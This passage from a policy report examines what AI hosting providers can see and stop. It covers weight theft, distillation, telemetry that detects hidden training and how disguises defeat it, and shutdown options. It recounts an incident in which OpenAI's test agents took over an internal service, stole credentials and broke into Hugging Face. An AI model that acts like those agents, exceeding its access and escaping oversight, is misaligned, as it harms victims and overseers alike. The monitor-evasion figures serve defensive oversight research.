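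There is more measured evidence about criminals who use other people's models without stealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reported that a decoy set up by the security company Symantec to look like an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most came from people looking for open models, trying stolen credentials or searching for exposed settings files. The targets of such attacks include self-hosted servers left open to the internet, so strangers can sometimes use a model even when a company keeps it on its own premises.

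Clouds have the same problem. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes criminals and state-linked groups breaking into companies' cloud servers to run AI models at the victims' expense. It adds that models companies move onto their own servers will also become targets. This reporting doesn't measure theft of weights, but files on a server that intruders can use are probably not well protected.

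### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without obtaining its weights by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The new model has different weights and may not match the original at everything, but its maker avoids much of the cost of developing its abilities from scratch.

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six AI companies based in China of using distillation on an industrial scale to extract abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation is not a court finding.

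Moving the weights to a safer building wouldn't have stopped customers from collecting the model's answers to train their own. The useful defences are checks on who the customers are and limits on how much each may ask, which RAND includes from SL3 upwards. A hosted service gives the developer an advantage here, because whoever runs it can look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. If the model runs on a customer's own server and the developer can't see its use, the customer could collect answers continuously. The developer would have to rely on the contract, or on software that caps the number of answers.

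### The missing numbers

To compare the arrangements, researchers would need to know how many copies of unpublished weights each holds and for how long. Ten thefts from private servers and five from clouds would mean little if nobody knew how many copies each held. Researchers would also need a record of every confirmed theft and serious attempt, including where the copy was, whether the files were encrypted, what access the thief already had and how long the owner took to notice.

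Even complete records would take years to give a clear answer. If 100 hospitals each held a copy for a year and none was stolen, the true risk could still be 3% per hospital per year. At that rate, 100 hospitals would have a theft-free year about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Developers and hosts have reasons to keep incidents quiet, since reporting them can cause embarrassment and help the next attacker. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing information about incidents as the field's second most important priority, and methods for auditing AI companies' security as the seventh. Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in more audits.

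Controlled tests could produce evidence sooner. The same team of professional security testers could try to steal a dummy file the size of a real model from a sample of cloud accounts and customers' servers. They would try once as outsiders and once with an ordinary technician's access, and record how often they succeeded and how long it took anyone to notice.

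## What can a hosting provider see and stop?

A company that rents out AI chips can see that a customer kept 500 of them busy all night, but it normally can't see what the customer was doing with them. A marketplace operator sees much more. When Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, for example, the prompts and answers pass through Amazon's systems. Either kind of company could help oversee AI only as far as it can recognise a problem from what it sees and stop the model without cutting off too many other people.

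### What a host's records reveal

Hosts keep records of their customers' activity to send bills, fix faults and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues studied hosts' privacy policies and interviewed six hosting companies between October 2023 and February 2024. The table is based on their findings.

| Record | What a host can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Who is renting the chips | A customer can fake much of it |
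| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Doesn't show what the chips were doing |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one large job | A customer can disguise the pattern, usually at a cost in speed |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the chips are serving outside users | Reveals the amount of data but not its meaning |
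| How busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the customer is training a model | Only some hosts collect it |

A bill alone can rule out a very large training run. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Even at top speed, they could complete no more than:

1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2.6 million seconds = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the host wouldn't need to look further unless the customer was also renting chips elsewhere.

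Network traffic also helps a provider distinguish training a model from serving it to the public. In a large training run, the chips exchange a lot of data with one another in a regular pattern and very little with the internet, while a model that serves the public receives questions and sends answers all day.

Suppose a biotech company runs a model on 64 rented chips. The host can probably tell that the company is using the chips to answer questions. It can't tell which model the company is running, or whether a question is about making a vaccine or a weapon. If the company used Claude on Bedrock, Amazon would know which model it was using and could check the questions. But Amazon wouldn't know what the company did with the answers, or what it asked a different model on another provider's machines.

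### Telling training from other work

Training a model loads a chip differently than answering questions does. To answer a question, the chip passes data forward through the model's layers. Training adds a backward pass through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as answering for the same amount of text.

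In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a host could detect training without reading a customer's code or data. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

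That error rate would be a problem for a host with many honest customers. Suppose it checks 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training. If the same rates apply, the software would catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be false. The host could set the software to flag fewer jobs, but it would then miss more training. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the customer but not to close its account.

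Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways and improved the software over five rounds. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% against disguises that were new to it. That average excludes the hardest cases, in which the evader had studied how an earlier version worked. In those cases, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Once the software had been trained on a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A host would therefore have to keep its software secret and update it often. The tests used at most eight chips at once, so they are only indirect evidence about a cluster of 50,000. However, disguised training was easier to detect on several chips than on one.

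A customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't change the readings the host takes from the chips, but a server's owner can, because the owner controls the software that reports them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements without relying on that software, by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The improved software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%.

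A monitor can learn what a customer's declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording accidentally leaves something out, the inspector can tell because the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, but a customer who tampers with the recording can cause the monitor to miss training without raising any alarm. A host would face this problem too, since the customer decides what runs on the chips while the host is recording.

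A meter on a whole data centre is easier to install than a sensor on every chip. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of observations. Since each observation lasted five minutes, a data centre doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day.

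With a full day of power data, the detector caught at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise, even under a much stricter limit of one false alarm in 1,000 runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result, so it would be very expensive for a large model. But all the power data was simulated, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could also trigger the detector.

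Power draw is a better guide to the kind of work a machine is doing than to the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that some operations need much more energy than others, so a little energy-intensive work can draw the same power as a lot of less intensive work. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of calculation run faster than the declared kind. On real chips, the team hid at least 41%. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, lowered the limit on hidden work to about 6%.

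Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads by their power use would be difficult if a government was trying to cheat. They consider one alternative promising, which is to make large training runs impractical. An inspector could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough to send text to users but not to train one model across many groups. A host could offer the same arrangement to a customer that says it only wants to serve a finished model.

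These methods may become less useful as AI changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for oversight, partly because developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers. Even a perfect training detector wouldn't show whether a finished model is doing something dangerous.

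### Keeping data private from the overseer

Confidential computing prevents the host from reading a customer's weights and prompts, but also from checking that the customer is running the model it declared or that the model's safety filter is on. The host can still measure power use and network traffic.

Those measurements aren't perfectly private either. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover models' structure and even their weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A detailed sensor installed for oversight could therefore help a thief. The simulated data-centre meter needed two readings a second, while the sensor on the H200 took about ten million. A regulator that only wants to know whether someone is training a large model should prefer the slower meter.

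One possible compromise is to use the proofs that Heim and colleagues suggest, which reveal only selected facts about a customer's work. The customer and the host would agree on a small monitoring program, which would run beside the model in the protected part of the machine and send the host an attested report. A hospital's weekly report might show that the approved model had answered 40,000 questions with its safety filter on, but the host wouldn't see any of the questions. A developer could use the same method to prove that it had run a particular safety test or hadn't trained on a particular set of data.

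The report would contain only what the two sides had thought to ask for. A count of questions, for example, wouldn't reveal that a model had started attacking another company. The program could look for such behaviour, but the customer would have to let it examine everything the model did, and the host would have to trust the program to identify the behaviour correctly.

The cheap physical attacks described earlier would make such a report least reliable on a customer's own premises, where the customer it describes has the best opportunity to forge it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring there would need readings that the owner can't alter, signatures to protect those readings in transit to the inspector, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's paper on hidden computing, chips with tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring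 software didn't yet exist in November 2026.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real-world test of who notices when AI agents misbehave. OpenAI was testing the agents in its own research environment, which used at least some services from a public cloud company that OpenAI's technical report doesn't name. The table combines the report's dates with Hugging Face's announcement.

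| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in a test. On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts the service down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
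| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion has affected its own data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a new alert, which nobody yet connects with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. |

Hugging Face, the victim, recognised the attack before OpenAI, the agents' developer, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two security teams connected. OpenAI stopped the tests after its own alert.

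OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI's account of how it detected and contained the agents doesn't mention a warning from its cloud company, though the company may have noticed something and told OpenAI privately. The agents had obtained working credentials for parts of OpenAI's cloud account, so their actions there may have looked like those of OpenAI's staff. Traffic from an AI developer to Hugging Face is also normal. A detector for AI training wouldn't have helped, because the agents were finished models being tested.

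The agents used two other hosts. They ran code through an application that a customer had put on Modal, a cloud platform, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. They also stored files in someone's account with a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI's investigators identified that account themselves and had the agents' public files removed.

Hugging Face is also a host, since it stores other people's models and data. But it caught the agents because they had broken into its own systems, and any well-defended victim might have caught them too. Its detection is therefore weak evidence that a host would notice a customer's model attacking someone else.

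OpenAI had far more information than any outside host, and it still didn't act in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had turned them off to measure the models' full abilities. If that's right, the most useful monitor would have been one with access to the agents' actions, which a company that only rents out chips doesn't have.

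Outsiders have checked only part of this history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and OpenAI's response after 19 July.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that breaches involving its own models had occurred as far back as April. The delay doesn't show whether a host missed the breaches, noticed them but didn't report them, or had no way of seeing them.

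### What happens when someone pulls the plug

The company that can stop a model fastest may also cut off the most people in doing so. The table compares the options for stopping a model when its operator won't cooperate.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who else may lose service | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | The marketplace operator, for one customer or for everyone | Every customer using that model, if the operator switches it off completely | The developer's own service and copies on other clouds |
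| Rented account in a shared cloud | The cloud company, by suspending the account | Users of everything else in the account | Copies in other accounts or with other hosts |
| Dedicated servers in a provider's building | The provider, by cutting the network or power | Users of those servers, but normally no neighbouring customers | Copies on the customer's other machines |
| Customer's premises | The customer, or sometimes the supplier at the next restart | Anyone who relies on that server | Any other copy the customer has made |

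A marketplace operator has the most precise control because it can block one request, one customer or one version of a model. A host that rents out chips may have to suspend the customer's whole account. If a hospital group ran a faulty model and its appointment system in the same account, suspending the account could also cut patients off from the appointment system.

In a shared cloud, the host can use software to suspend one account while leaving the others running. Removing the hardware can also cut off other customers, as happened when the FBI took servers from DigitalOne. Dedicated machines reduce this risk, but shutting down a developer that rents a whole cluster could still leave its own users without service, and there may be millions of them.

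In many emergencies, cutting the machine's outside connections would be a better first step than turning it off. The model could no longer reach other companies' systems, and investigators could still examine the machine's memory. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July, when it blocked outgoing connections from the affected part of its research environment. If the model ran on a hospital's own server, doctors might be able to keep using it over the local network, but a public service would go offline either way.

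Stopping one copy of a model doesn't stop the others. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and the company had locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled the environment, it took nine days after tracing the attack to find that version. A cloud company would have been even less likely to find every copy, since it can search only its own machines and may not be able to recognise a model there.

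OpenAI also moved the saved versions of the models to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make it harder for staff or agents to restart the models.

A host would also have to decide quickly on little evidence. OpenAI's staff knew in June which test was causing the trouble, and they let it continue. A technician at a cloud company might see only odd traffic from one of the company's largest customers and be even less willing to cut it off. The contract could make this decision easier by letting the host block suspicious connections immediately but requiring the developer or a regulator to agree before the host shut down the whole service.

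If the owner of an on-premise server refuses to stop the model and no supplier controls its restart, the authorities have to get a court order and go to the building. This is likely to affect fewer bystanders than shutting down a cloud-hosted model, but the model could keep running for days in the meantime.

### What incident reports would need to disclose

To judge whether hosts add any oversight, outsiders would need to know what the host saw and did in each incident. A useful report would include:

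- the companies that owned and administered the machines, including any cloud company
- the time of every relevant alert, who received it and what set it off
- what the host could see at the time and whether anyone there looked at it
- when the developer, the host and the victim first contacted one another
- who stopped the model, how they did it and how long it took
- when the last known copy stopped running
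- which uninvolved customers lost service, and for how long

The report is fairly detailed about OpenAI's own alerts and the steps OpenAI took. But it doesn't name the cloud company, so outsiders can't ask that company what its records showed.

Hosts would also have to publish how many of their alerts turned out to be false. A cloud company's warning to OpenAI on 10 July would be less impressive if the company had sent 500 similar warnings that month. Hosts should also report the cases in which they stopped a model before it did harm, because otherwise the public record would contain mostly their failures.

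OpenAI and its cloud company could still use the records from July to test whether a host can detect such an attack. They could give independent analysts only the information the host had, mix the days from 8 to 20 July with ordinary days, and ask the analysts to find the attack. If the analysts found it without many false alarms, cloud companies could probably help catch the next one. If they found it only after seeing what the agents had written and done, the developer or a marketplace operator that handles the content would be better suited to the job.
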